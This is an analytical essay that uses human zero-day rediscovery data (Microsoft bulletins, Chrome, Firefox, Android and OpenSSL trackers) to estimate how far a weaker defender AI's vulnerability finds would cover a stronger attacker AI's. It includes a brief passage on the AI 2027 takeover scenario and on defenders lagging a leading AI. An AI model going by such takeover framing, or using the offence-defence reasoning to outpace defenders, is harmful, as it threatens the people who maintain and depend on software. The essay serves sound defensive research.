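# Do human zero-day rediscovery rates predict how far a weaker defender AI's findings overlap with a stronger attacker AI's?

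## What overlap means and which number is wanted

Vulnerability rediscovery occurs when two or more parties independently find the same software flaw. Since at least 2005, researchers have published estimates of how often this happens. Much of the interest came from a dispute about governments, over how likely an adversary is to have the same flaw that an intelligence agency is keeping secret for its own use. AI systems that search code for flaws raise a new version of the question, which is what share of the flaws found by a stronger attacker AI a weaker defender AI would also find. The human figures are a natural starting point, but they describe people, mostly in crowds, and it is unclear how well they apply to two AIs of unequal ability.

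### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone make the software do something its owner does not permit. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), cites estimates of 3 to 20 programming errors per 1,000 lines of code before thorough review. Most programming errors are not vulnerabilities, and even fewer are useful to an attacker, who needs an exploit, which is code that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. An exploit may combine several vulnerabilities, and repairing one of them can then be enough to stop it from working.

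A patch is a change to the code that removes a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, and so has had zero days to patch. Attackers value zero-days because they work even against organisations that install every patch on time. Ablon and Bogart also use the term more loosely, for any vulnerability without a public fix.

Software makers employ people to look for vulnerabilities, and many also run a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. A finder who goes to the maker will often agree to an embargo, a period in which both keep the flaw secret while the maker prepares a fix. Other finders sell to governments or criminals, and Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) note in *Taking Stock* that malicious buyers will almost always pay more than the maker. Some searchers read code by hand, while others run a fuzzer, a program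 that tests software automatically, typically by feeding it masses of odd inputs and watching for crashes. According to Ablon and Bogart, fuzzing and manual analysis often find different flaws, so the choice of method affects overlap.

Rediscovery can happen within days. Heartbleed, a vulnerability in OpenSSL, an encryption library used by millions of websites, went unnoticed for years. Herr and colleagues recount that Neel Mehta of Google and researchers at the Finnish firm Codenomicon then found it separately within a few days of each other.

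Terminology varies across studies. Ablon and Bogart call it a collision when two parties find the same vulnerability. Their collision rate is the share of a private stock of vulnerabilities that outsiders find and make public within a stated time. Herr and colleagues use "bug collision" for a flaw that passes from one party's private knowledge into the public domain, but they measure a duplicate rate, which is the share of vulnerability records in a bug tracker that at least two different parties reported.

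### Why overlap matters

A defender who finds a flaw that an attacker holds and gets it fixed stops the attacker from using it, even without knowing which flaws the attacker had. Schneier's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* makes the strong claim that the patch denies the flaw to attackers forever.

Ablon and Bogart consider two sides, Blue and Red, that each keep a private stock of zero-days. If the two stocks are nearly the same, Blue has good reason to disclose its zero-days, because each disclosure also deprives Red of one. If the stocks barely overlap, Blue loses the use of its own zero-days by disclosing them, while most of Red's still work. They add that real decisions involve other factors, but that nobody can begin to make them without some idea of the overlap.

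The same reasoning appears in the debate over advanced AI. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, is a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years and, in one of two endings, kills almost everyone. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objected that the scenario lets the leading AI race ahead while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were. He grants that an attacker who alone had a superintelligent bug-finder would find plenty of flaws. But if strong bug-finders are available to everybody, he expects developers to run them on their own code and find all the flaws before release. He thinks defence is unrealistic only if one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else even somewhat keeps up.

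That condition assumes that a defender who is somewhat behind will find most of the holes the leader finds, since otherwise the leader keeps a private supply. Buterin does not put a number on this overlap.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, an online discussion of the essay, was less hopeful. He feared that defenders six months behind would lose, partly because the stronger AI might think of a strategy they had not. He would be somewhat reassured if several companies were within three months of the frontier. Tom Davidson replied that six months seemed fine, because an AI takeover and the building of physical infrastructure would both take years. Abram Demski thought Buterin's picture required many more independent powers, and doubted that even thousands of AI companies would provide them, since they would all train with similar methods on similar data. In bug-hunting,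 though, that similarity may help the defender, because searchers with similar training seem more likely to find the same flaws.

Kokotajlo and Davidson measure leads in months. Converting a six-month lead into a count of flaws that only one AI finds requires an estimate of overlap, and the lead itself may change. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin said that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same. Faster-than-exponential growth widens a small lead, and a sudden leap by one party could make it decisive.

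Much also depends on what remains to be found. Chauvin (2026), in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, describes a limit in which defenders have found every vulnerability and attackers are left with an "empty zero-day arsenal". Alternatively, each new generation of models may keep discovering more elaborate flaws, in which case a defender with last year's model would always miss the newest ones. Chauvin calls both positions reasonable. The difference matters a lot to defenders because they face a problem that *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes as "many-to-one", in which the defence must secure many vulnerabilities while the offence needs a single success. For example, if defenders fix 90 of an attacker's 100 zero-days, the attacker still has ten.

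### Coverage and its ceiling

The quantity to estimate is coverage, the share of the attacker's vulnerabilities that the defender also finds. If A is the set of vulnerabilities that the attacker has found and D the set that the defender has found, then

coverage = (number of vulnerabilities in both A and D) ÷ (number in A).

Suppose the attacker finds 100 vulnerabilities in some body of software and the defender finds 40, 30 of which the attacker also found. Together they have found 100 + 40 − 30 = 110 distinct vulnerabilities. These counts give three different percentages, and people call all of them "the overlap".

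| What the percentage measures | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage: share of the attacker's finds that the defender also has | 30 ÷ 100 | 30% |
| Share of the defender's finds that the attacker also has | 30 ÷ 40 | 75% |
| Shared finds as a share of all distinct finds | 30 ÷ 110 | 27% |

The 75% is the easiest figure to misread. The attacker already knows three quarters of the defender's finds, but the defender has missed 70 of the attacker's 100 vulnerabilities. A defender who somehow learned only the 75% might wrongly conclude that the two find nearly the same vulnerabilities.

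The 27% is the figure closest to a bug tracker's duplicate rate. If both parties reported everything to one tracker, it would hold 110 records, 30 of them with two reporters. The 12.7% duplicate rate of Herr and colleagues is a share of this kind, although many parties reported to their trackers. This share does not depend on which party is the attacker. If the defender found 100 and the attacker 40, with the same 30 in common, the duplicate rate would still be 27%, but coverage would rise from 30% to 75%. Calculating coverage from the duplicate rate therefore also requires the number that each side found.

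Those two numbers also limit coverage. The shared finds cannot outnumber the defender's finds, so coverage can never exceed the defender's count divided by the attacker's count, which in the example is 40 ÷ 100, or 40%. Even if the defender were a perfect copy of the attacker that stopped early, with all 40 of its finds on the attacker's list, coverage would still be 40%.

Coverage is in fact the product of two of these ratios:

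coverage = (share of the defender's finds that the attacker also has) × (defender's finds ÷ attacker's finds) = 75% × 40% = 30%.

Making the searchers more similar would raise the 75%, but the 40% can rise only if the defender finds more vulnerabilities or the attacker finds fewer. To reach 90% coverage against this attacker, a defender must find at least 90 of the vulnerabilities the attacker finds.

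A weaker AI can still find as many vulnerabilities as a stronger one, or more, if its owner runs it for longer or on many more machines. If the defender found 150 vulnerabilities, including 60 of the attacker's 100, coverage would be 60%, and the defender's total would no longer cap coverage below 100%. A claim such as "model X covers 30% of model Y" therefore has to state how much searching each side did, in which software and over what period.

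Measured coverage also depends on what counts as the same vulnerability. Herr and colleagues accept a closely related flaw if it is similar enough to be functionally identical. Ablon and Bogart separately define a "close collision", in which researchers find different vulnerabilities in the same place in the code. A loose matching rule raises measured coverage, perhaps too far, because a patch for one flaw can leave a neighbouring flaw open. The attacker's list should arguably contain only flaws that the attacker can use, and these vary with the attacker's abilities. Herr and colleagues point out that an intelligence organisation can combine low-value vulnerabilities into a working exploit, while a less capable group would have to wait for a better vulnerability.

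### Four numbers that pass for one another

Published overlap figures are easy to confuse because they differ in who finds the flaw second and how long the finders had. A figure may give the overlap between two named parties or the chance that anyone in a crowd finds the same flaw, and it may be a rate per year or a total over many years.

The question about AI concerns the overlap between two specific parties, which has proved very hard to observe among human searchers. Ablon and Bogart wanted to compare Blue with Red. They had the records of one private research group, which they describe under the pseudonym BUSBY, and used its stock as a stand-in for Blue's. They could not get Red's, so they compared BUSBY's stock with what the public had found, assuming that the public behaves somewhat like a private adversary. They call this assumption weak because the two can differ in focus, motivation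 and sophistication. They treat the result as a floor for the overlap with Red, but it may not be one, because a single adversary, even a skilled one, might find fewer of BUSBY's flaws than the whole public does.

A group called the Shadow Brokers leaked part of another private stock, that of the US National Security Agency. Of five serious vulnerabilities in the leak, Herr and colleagues count one that somebody else had already discovered. They warn readers to treat this 20% figure sceptically, because nobody outside the agency knows what part of its stock leaked. Even if the five were a random sample, one in five would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 1% to 70%. The figure again counts discovery by anyone, not by a particular rival.

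A group of searchers is at least as likely to find a particular flaw as any one of its members, and can be far more likely. If fifty hypothetical searchers each had an independent 1% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%. Using that figure for a single defender would overstate the defender's chance by a factor of about forty. Group figures can also be too low, because they usually count only flaws that somebody made public and miss discoveries that finders keep to themselves.

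Confusing a yearly rate with a total over many years is a simpler mistake but just as misleading. For the same stock of vulnerabilities, Ablon and Bogart calculate that outsiders had found and published a median of 0.87% in a 90-day interval, 5.76% in a year, and about 40% over the full 14 years. These figures are all correct, but people who quote the yearly one tend to conclude that rediscovery is rare, and the 14-year one would support the opposite conclusion.

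For an attacker AI and a defender AI, the useful number is the total overlap over a stated window, from when the defender starts searching to when the attacker uses the flaw. The window's length in calendar time is a poor guide to how much searching gets done, because a human team can only do so much in a year, while an AI's effort depends largely on how much computing its owner is willing to buy.

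### When a shared find protects

The attacker can still exploit a vulnerability on both lists until the fix is in place. To prevent an attack, the defender has to report the flaw or repair it directly, the maker has to release a patch, and the people who run the software have to install it, all before the attacker uses the flaw.

Some vulnerabilities will never be patched. Ablon and Bogart call a vulnerability "immortal" if it sits in a product that nobody maintains. Other vulnerabilities can be patched, but doing so is expensive. One proposal for guarding against an AI takeover would have AI companies use their internal systems to find and fix every findable flaw in open-source software. *Patching all security relevant open source software* gives a rough median cost of $1.9 billion, with a 90% range from $31 million to $168 billion, and warns that the work would be hard on the maintainers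 who have to handle the patches. The range is so wide that the median is not very informative, but the burden on maintainers seems real anywhere within it.

A defender can also find the right flaw but misjudge how serious it is. In one case from the BUSBY data, the public record listed a vulnerability as a way to make a system unavailable, while BUSBY was using it to gain higher privileges on the system, which most people would consider more serious. A defender AI that made the same mistake might leave the flaw at the bottom of its queue. The finding would count towards coverage but wouldn't protect anyone until the flaw was fixed.

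AI also makes embargoes harder to maintain. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (September 2026), Schneier relayed a developer's report that their own AI agents could find an exploit from little more than a rough idea of the flaw, before the public patch was available. The programmer Simon Willison commented that discovery at this speed looked incompatible with existing embargo practice in open source. Such cases also complicate measurement, because a second finder who starts from a rumour has not discovered the flaw independently. Records that count such finds as rediscoveries will overstate how often two searchers find the same flaw on their own.

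Attackers lose some vulnerabilities even when no defender finds them. Ablon and Bogart found flaws that had disappeared from current versions of a product because programmers had rewritten the code for other reasons, with no sign that anyone had noticed a security problem. Coverage excludes these losses, so it is not quite the same as the share of the attacker's stock that stops working.

A coverage estimate should start with the human data and what each study counted. Those data need correction because every study misses some second finds, and the studies allow very different lengths of time for one to occur. They also need adjustment for unequal finders, since the human studies do not compare a weaker searcher with a stronger one, and that gap in ability, or capability margin, is central to the AI case. Evidence from AI systems in 2026 can then show whether the adjusted figure is roughly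 right. It makes sense to settle on an estimate and work out what the attacker keeps only after that check.

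## Counting duplicate reports in browsers, Android and OpenSSL

Outsiders rarely see private stocks of zero-days, so most estimates of rediscovery come from software makers' records of who reported each flaw. If a maker records both reports when two people submit the same flaw, researchers can work out how often this happens. But the main Chrome figure in the largest study discussed here had to be withdrawn in the month of publication, for reasons that would apply equally to counts of AI findings.

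### Earlier estimates

*The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) was a reply to Eric Rescorla. Rescorla had argued that software contains so many vulnerabilities that a well-meaning researcher would seldom find one an attacker was also about to find. On that view, publishing flaws mostly does harm, because it tells attackers about ones they would otherwise have missed. To refute this, Ozment only had to show that rediscovery was not rare.

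Ozment used Microsoft's security bulletins, the notices that accompany patches, because they sometimes credit more than one finder. The bulletins for 2002 to 2004 list 288 vulnerabilities. Microsoft credited nobody for 106 of them, presumably because its own staff had found them or they were already public. Of the remaining 182, 14 (7.7%) had two or three independent reporters. Shared credit can also mean that people worked together, so he read the reporters' own accounts and wrote to them. He counted two reporters as independent if at least one of them said they were.

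Dividing by all 288 vulnerabilities instead of the 182 credited ones would lower the rate to 4.9%. Both rates miss some rediscoveries, because if Microsoft's staff had already found a flaw that an outsider then reported, the bulletin would probably have credited only the outsider.

Ozment could also see only the second reports that arrived while Microsoft was working on a patch. Patching usually took less than three months and rarely more than seven. Yet half of his 14 rediscovered flaws had been open for over four months, and three for more than a year. This would be expected if flaws that stay open longer are reported by more people, but 14 cases are too few to establish it.

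*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) compared the cost of the Chrome and Firefox bug bounties with the cost of hiring security researchers, and rediscovery was a side issue. Two sources report its rediscovery rate differently. Herr and colleagues give a mean of 4.6% for Chrome, while CERT/CC's guidance, *Independent Discovery*, gives 15 out of 668 vulnerabilities, or about 2.2%. The 4.6% may be an average of the rates in smaller groups of records, which can differ from the rate across all records. The count is more useful to other researchers because they can check it and combine it with their own data.

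The lowest figure in this early literature comes from a simulation. Moussouris and Siegel (2017) modelled the zero-day market as stocks and flows in *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, slides they presented at the RSA security conference in 2015. In their model, software starts with a pool of undiscovered vulnerabilities. Attackers move some into a stockpile, defenders find and patch others, and each side gains or loses skill as people learn, join and leave. How fast defenders drain the stockpile depends heavily on how strongly the two sides' discoveries correlate.

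With the parameters they chose, the overlap was 9% for young software and 0.8% for hardened software, meaning software from which people have already removed many flaws. They attribute the difference to some vulnerabilities being harder to find than others. When software is new, both sides tend to find the easy ones. Once those are gone, both sides are choosing among hard ones, so they are less likely to find the same flaw.

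This was the only project of the three that directly studied attackers and defenders. According to *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, the bug-bounty company HackerOne's own account, the project aimed to learn what helps defenders find flaws that attackers already hold, and it found that better tools help more than extra people. But the 9% and 0.8% are outputs of a model, and Herr and colleagues note that nobody had published a formal paper describing its method and data. The slides also label the figure only as "overlap", which could be any of the three percentages distinguished earlier. It is plausible that overlap shrinks as software hardens, which would be bad for a weaker defender, but the specific numbers should carry very little weight.

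### The four-project count

Herr and colleagues set out to replace these scattered figures with one large dataset. They approached more than a dozen companies and open-source projects, but could not get records from Apple, Microsoft or Cisco. Their final dataset covered the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL. They included only vulnerabilities that the maker had rated high or critical in severity, except in OpenSSL, where they also included medium ones.

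In their duplicate rate, a record with eleven duplicates, the highest number they found, counts once, just like a record with a single duplicate. The revised version of October 2017 has these counts:

| Software | Period | Records examined | Records with a duplicate | Duplicate rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
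| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| Total | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Two thirds of the records come from Chrome, so the overall rate of 12.7% mostly reflects Chrome. A larger share of Android records would have raised the overall rate even if people had searched in the same way.

The OpenSSL rate is too uncertain to show that OpenSSL differs from the browsers. If the 57 records were a random sample, two duplicates would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 12%, which includes Chrome's rate. The count of two also depends on punctuation, because Herr and colleagues treated finders joined by "and" as collaborators and finders joined by "&" as independent. At least one duplicate is missing, because OpenSSL's records credit only one of the two finders of Heartbleed.

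Android's rate is the highest and the hardest to check. A Google employee combined the public Android tracker with an internal one, removed records that appeared in both, and passed on the result. Other researchers can see the dates and public identifiers but not the internal records behind them. Some of the duplicates are records that Google had merged. Merged records caused the problem in the Chrome data, although Herr and colleagues saw no sign of the same problem in Android. Several duplicates are also related to Stagefright, a flaw in how Android handled media files that a security firm announced at a major conference in 2015. After an announcement like that, many people search the same code at the same time.

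The gap between Android and Chrome is too wide to be due to chance, but it could come from differences in record-keeping, publicity or the time each team took to fix flaws. The data can't separate these from a real difference in how easily people find the same flaw.

### How the Chrome figure changed

The first version of the study, published in July 2017, had much higher numbers. Herr and colleagues concluded in the abstract that people independently discover 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities at least twice within a year. Most of the data came from the bug tracker for Chromium, the open-source project that provides most of Chrome's code. They found 468 duplicates among 3,397 Chromium records of high or critical severity, a rate of 13.8%. They counted a record as a duplicate if the tracker marked it as one or if a comment showed that it had been merged with another record.

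However, developers merge records for tidiness, so a merge doesn't necessarily mean that a second party found the flaw. Google's automated fuzzing system, ClusterFuzz, rates the severity of the crashes it causes and files reports with only light human review. When one flaw can crash a browser in several ways, ClusterFuzz may file several reports. Developers later merge these, and the tracker shows duplicates even though only one party found the flaw. In other cases, the same person had reported a flaw twice.

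CyberScoop's *Study*, a news report from the week the study was published, includes objections from Dave Aitel, then chief executive of the security firm Immunity. He thought that many of the flaws came from fuzzing, a fairly basic technique, and that the study confused what bounty hunters find with what an adversary can find. One critic went through the 468 Chrome duplicates and judged most of them to be repeat reports from the automated system. By that rough recount, perhaps 45 were genuine, namely those with a CVE number, an identifier from a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. That would be a duplicate rate of 1.3%.

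In *What You See Is What You Get*, a note on the website Lawfare dated 27 July, Herr and Schneier (2017) accepted that they had misread the tracker. They had started checking the Chrome records by hand, and their first pass gave a rate of 6% to 9%, "depending on the time window used". The final rate in the October paper was 10.8%.

| Version | Duplicates and records | Rate | What counted as a duplicate |
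| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July paper | 468 of 3,397 | 13.8% | Any record with duplicate status or a merge |
| Critic's recount | about 45 of 3,397 | 1.3% | Only duplicates with a CVE number |
| Lawfare note | no count | 6–9% | Reports from two different parties, in the stable release of Chrome |
| October paper | 195 of 1,798 | 10.8% | The same, after a hand check and a new pass through the whole tracker |

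The critic's test was probably too strict, because a flaw can lack a CVE number even though two people found it. The October paper includes one such flaw, which a CERT researcher and a Chrome contributor reported ten days apart in December 2010.

Both versions used nearly the same definition, so the rise from 6–9% to 10.8% may be due to the time window. In the October data, 6.9% of Chrome records had a duplicate within a month of the first report and 9.5% within three months, which roughly matches the range in the note.

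Herr and colleagues describe the October results as largely in line with the original ones, which is fair for the headline rate, since it fell by only three percentage points. But the number of duplicates fell by 58%, and the rate held up because the number of records also fell by 47%, mostly through the restriction to the stable release. Removing the false duplicates while keeping the old denominator would have given a rate of 5.7%. A rate that barely changes after a correction is therefore weak evidence that the original data were sound. Firefox had a milder version of the same problem. Its rate fell from 17.1% to 14.0% once Herr and colleagues required two different reporters and a severity of high or critical.

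The July version contained a second error, which matters more for the AI question. It took another group's estimate that the US National Security Agency held 50 to 250 zero-days, multiplied it by the paper's duplicate rate, and assumed that half of the resulting finds would be unusable or in friendly hands. It concluded that rediscovery of the US government's secret flaws might account for up to a third of the zero-days that defenders detect in use each year. In the note, Herr and Schneier called this a thought experiment at best, because nobody outside the agency knows whether its vulnerabilities resemble the ones in a public tracker. They removed it from the October paper. Multiplying a stronger AI's private stock of vulnerabilities by 12.7% relies on the same assumption of resemblance, with even less evidence for it.

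### Rules for cleaning the data

The October revision contains a usable procedure for deciding which duplicates are real. A pair of reports should meet four conditions.

- The reports come from two different parties. A company counts as one party, so ClusterFuzz finding a flaw twice is not a rediscovery, and neither is a Google employee finding what ClusterFuzz had already found. ClusterFuzz and an outsider do count as two parties. Some critics disliked this, but Herr and colleagues reply that attackers use fuzzers as well. By the same rule, two runs of one AI model by the same company would count as a single finder.
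- Both reports have the same root cause. The Chromium tracker linked two later reports, each from a different person, to a flaw in how Chrome handles a text file form. One of them turned out to concern a separate piece of software. Ozment had a similar worry about Microsoft, which may have combined two distinct flaws under one heading and credited both finders.
- Both reports are valid. Nobody could reproduce the other report about the text file form, so it didn't count either.
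- The flaw was present in a released version. Developers put out test versions of a browser every night or every week, and they find and fix many flaws there within a short time. Attackers gain little from flaws that never reach ordinary users. For this reason the study used only Chrome's stable release and Firefox's long-term releases.

These rules remove false duplicates but can't establish that the two finders worked independently. CERT/CC points out that researchers talk to each other, and a casual remark about finding interesting things in a product can lead someone else to look there. Bug bounties can make this worse. CERT/CC has seen finders share a flaw before reporting it so that several people could submit it and perhaps share in a larger payout. Ozment dealt with the problem by writing to the people involved, which was feasible for a few dozen reporters but would take much more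 work for 340 records.

Herr and colleagues acknowledge that they may also have discarded real duplicates under these rules, because they did not compare the detailed crash records for each report.

### Errors in both directions

Tracker data miss second finds mainly because of the limited rediscovery window, the time between the first report of a vulnerability and its public fix. After the fix, a second finder has almost nothing to gain from reporting the flaw, so the tracker doesn't show how many more people would have found it had it stayed unfixed. For open-source projects the window can be very short. A person affiliated with OpenSSL suggested to Herr and colleagues that it might last only seven days.

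This also makes it misleading to treat the duplicate rate as a yearly rate, as Herr and colleagues do when they compare their range of 10.8% to 21.9% with RAND's one-year figure of about 5.8%. If the maker fixes a flaw after a month, other people have had only that month to report it again, and the tracker can't show how many would have done so in a full year.

Makers fail to record some second finds even within the window. People at Cisco and Apple told Herr and colleagues that internal teams may fix flaws without leaving a record, and if an outsider later reports one of these flaws, many makers are unlikely to log it as a duplicate. For example, two outsiders reported a 2012 Chrome flaw a week apart, and a member of Google's security team then mentioned in a comment that Google had found it too. Without the second outsider's report, the study's method would have missed the rediscovery,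 because Google's own discovery appeared only in the comment. Attackers' finds are missing altogether, since attackers have no reason to report them to the maker.

Other errors push the rate up. Some bounty hunters submit the same flaw under several aliases, and a rule that checks only for two different reporters counts these as rediscoveries. Publicity also produces duplicates that are not fully independent. Herr and colleagues mention two well-known researchers whose published finds in Microsoft's malware scanner showed others where to look. They also suspect that reading about one flaw in Chrome's relatively open tracker may have led people to similar ones. A maker that fixes flaws slowly will also show a higher rate than a fast one, because its flaws stay open to second reports for longer.

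Herr and colleagues believe that the true rate is higher than the one they measured. This seems right for the share of vulnerabilities that a second party will eventually find, because discoveries after the patch can only add to it. It is less clear whether the rate for two parties who never communicate is above 12.7%, because tips and publicity account for an unknown share of the duplicates. Neither Ozment nor Herr and colleagues estimated the size of either error, so an adjusted figure such as 20% or 30% would be a guess.

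### From a crowd to a pair

A duplicate rate measures the chance that anyone else reports the same flaw, whereas a defender AI is a single searcher. Reversing the earlier calculation about fifty searchers gives a first idea of how large the difference is. Suppose that after somebody has reported a flaw, n other searchers each have the same independent chance p of reporting it before the fix. If R is the duplicate rate, then

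R = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and therefore p = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/n).

With R = 12.7% and n = 50, this gives p = 1 − 0.873^(1/50), or about 0.27%. A single searcher would then have about a 1 in 370 chance of reporting a given flaw that someone else had already reported.

The 50 is an assumption. Nobody counted the people who were searching this software, and the answer depends almost entirely on that number.

| Assumed number of other searchers | Chance that a particular one reports the flaw |
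| --- | --- |
| 1 | 12.7% |
| 10 | 1.3% |
| 50 | 0.27% |
| 500 | 0.027% |

The choice of software matters less. With 50 searchers, the chance would be 0.07% for OpenSSL, 0.23% for Chrome, 0.30% for Firefox and 0.49% for Android.

The Chrome crowd may well have been larger than 50. Finifter and colleagues counted 501 Chrome bounties over three years, and the most common number per recipient was one. This suggests that many people took part but most contributed little.

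The searchers were therefore far from equal, and this changes the result a lot. Suppose one of the fifty is much better equipped and has a 5% chance of reporting a given flaw. For the overall rate to stay at 12.7%, each of the other 49 would need a chance of only 0.17%, about a thirtieth as much. The duplicate rate would be the same if all fifty were equal, so it can't be used to tell the two groups apart. A defender AI with a large computing budget might resemble the well-equipped searcher more than the others, so 0.27% shouldn't be read as a forecast of AI coverage. That figure also reflects the effort an average person made during one rediscovery window, and an AI's owner can buy much more.

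Some vulnerabilities also seem to have been easier to find than others. Herr and colleagues found that about 20% of Chrome records with a duplicate had more than one, as did around 30% of those for Firefox and Android. If every flaw had been equally easy to find, fifty equal and independent searchers would have produced more than one duplicate in only about 6% of Chrome's duplicated records and 12% of Android's. Differences in difficulty are an obvious explanation for the excess, though some of it may come from publicity or from flaws that stayed open unusually long. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a later study of Chromium and Firefox, also reports significant differences in rediscovery between types of vulnerability.

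Counting the extra reports hardly changes the average. If the Chrome records with more than one duplicate had two or three each, the average searcher's chance would rise from 0.23% to between 0.26% and 0.30%. The extra reports do change how to interpret the average, which combines a small number of flaws that several people find with a much larger number that almost everybody misses.

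## Which vulnerabilities are found twice, and how soon

A duplicate rate of 10% could mean that every vulnerability has a one in ten chance of a second finder, or that one in ten is so easy to find that a second finder is certain and the rest will never be found again. A weaker defender that doubled its search effort would nearly double its coverage in the first case and gain nothing in the second. The truth is presumably in between. Herr and colleagues counted records with several duplicates, which suggests that some vulnerabilities attract more finders than others.

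### Development and stable releases

*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* has the largest dataset on which flaws are found twice. It covers 25,358 valid Chromium reports from September 2008 to September 2022, of which 3,905 were duplicates, and 6,066 Firefox reports from January 2012 to September 2022, of which 1,262 were duplicates. The researchers included flaws of every severity, traced each duplicate to the original report and dropped repeats by the same person. However, they compared individual reporters rather than companies, so a Google engineer who reported a flaw that Google's ClusterFuzz had already found seems to count as a second finder.

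They also separated flaws in stable releases, which ordinary people use, from flaws that affect only development releases, which mostly testers use.

| | Chromium, development | Chromium, stable | Firefox, development | Firefox, stable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of flaws with a second finder | 4.26% | 8.63% | 12.37% | 9.27% |
| Number of outside reporters | 198 | 1,297 | 285 | 413 |
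| Mean days from first report to fix | 12 | 81 | 103 | 74 |

Flaws in Chromium's development releases are half as likely to have a second finder as those in stable releases. This doesn't show that they are harder to find, because far fewer outsiders reported flaws there and Google fixed those flaws much faster. A crude correction is to divide each rate by the number of reporters and the number of days. Per reporter and per day, a second find was about 20 times as likely in a Chromium development release as in a stable one. The same ratio for Firefox was 1.4.

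The factor of 20 is almost certainly too high, because the reporter counts leave out Google's own staff and fuzzers, which produced about half of all Chromium reports and probably did much of the searching in development releases. Still, the direction in both browsers fits the researchers' explanation that people find the easy flaws during development and the ones that survive into a stable release are harder to find. It also fits Moussouris and Siegel's simulation, in which overlap shrank as software hardened. An attacker will mostly want flaws in stable releases, where a defender should expect less overlap than in tests on new code.

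### Severity, type and component

Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounties for other firms, gave Herr and colleagues duplicate rates from its internal data. On its five-tier severity scale, the rate was 16.9% for the most severe flaws, 28.1% for the second tier and 25.8% for the third. Herr and colleagues took these rates as a sign that people rediscover less severe flaws more often, and that their own rates, which mostly cover high and critical flaws, are lower than the rate for all flaws. They don't report the counts behind Bugcrowd's percentages, so the margin of error is unknown.

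The browser data show a more complicated pattern. In Chromium, people rediscovered critical flaws most often, but they rediscovered low-severity flaws more often than high or moderate ones. In Firefox, they rediscovered critical and high-severity flaws most often, followed by low-severity and then moderate ones. The researchers suggest that critical flaws attract more searchers because bounties rise with severity, and that many low-severity flaws are easy to find.

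Patching times help test these explanations. Google took a mean of 28 days to fix a critical Chromium flaw and 114 days to fix a low-severity one. Low-severity flaws therefore had about four times as long to receive a second report, which could account for their high rate even if they were no easier to find. The high rate for critical flaws is harder to explain this way, because they had the least time. Slower fixes might also explain some of Bugcrowd's pattern.

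The same check is useful for types of flaw. In Chromium, permission issues had the highest rediscovery rate, but they also took the longest to fix of the ten types listed, at 103 days. In Firefox, the highest rate was for incorrect type conversions, in which a program treats one kind of data as another. Mozilla fixed these faster than any other type listed, in 25 days, so either they are easier to find or more people look for them. Among components, the highest rates were in the browser interface for Chromium and in the networking code for Firefox. The differences between types and between components were statistically significant in both browsers.

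Overlap also depends on who is searching, since two searchers with different methods can each find many flaws but have few in common. Google's own people and tools most often reported errors in which Chromium accessed memory outside a block's bounds, while outsiders most often reported errors in which it used memory it had already released.

The flaws that attackers exploited also differed from those that outsiders reported. The researchers identified 37 exploited flaws in Chromium and 18 in Firefox. All the exploited Chromium flaws affected stable releases, compared with 78.9% of outsiders' reports. In Firefox, the component with the most exploited flaws was one that outsiders rarely reported on. This is weak evidence because there are so few cases, but it suggests that a rediscovery rate calculated from bounty reports may not apply to the flaws an attacker holds.

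### Why second reports come early

Second reports usually come soon after the first. The data from Herr and colleagues give these shares of all records with a duplicate by a certain time:

| Time since first report | Chrome | Android |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 6.9% | 13.9% |
| 3 months | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| 1 year | 10.2% | 21.9% |

Herr and colleagues conclude that more than 60% of rediscovery takes place within a month (68% for Chrome and 64% for Android), based on dividing the one-month figures by the one-year figures. The Android figure is less precise because Google supplied dates by month only. Of the 77 second reports, 20 came in the same month as the first, so the 64% seems to include all of the following calendar month. Two reports on 1 July and 31 August would then count as one month apart. Chrome's records have exact dates. More of its duplicates arrived in the first week than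 in any other period shown, and only 10 of 195 came more than six months after the first report.

This early peak has several possible causes. Easy flaws have many finders, so the second finder soon follows the first. A shared cue, such as a conference talk, a new tool or a fix for a related flaw, may send several people to the same code at the same time. The peak may also come from record-keeping, since a tracker stops collecting duplicates once the patch ships.

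Record-keeping alone can produce a large early peak in duplicates, because records close when a flaw is fixed. Suppose a second find is equally likely on every day and fixes arrive at random, after 30 days on average. Then 63% of recorded duplicates would fall within the first 30 days, without any clustering in how people search. The share would be 54% with a mean of 38 days, the figure for high-severity Chromium flaws, and 31% with a mean of 81 days, the figure for stable releases of Chromium. So the closing of records could account for much of Chrome's 68%, though probably not all of it.

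To remove this effect, the researchers in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* looked only at flaws that were still open. For each day t after the first report, they calculated

chance on day t = (open flaws that receive a duplicate on day t) ÷ (all flaws still open on day t).

If 1,000 flaws were still open on day ten and three of them were reported again that day, the chance of rediscovery on day ten would be 0.3%. A flaw leaves the calculation when the maker fixes it, so fast patching no longer makes late rediscovery look rare.

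The chance still fell over time in both browsers. It started higher and dropped steeply in development releases, while stable releases had a small early peak followed by a long tail. The researchers infer that people find a limited pool of flaws quickly and that the others may stay hidden for a long time.

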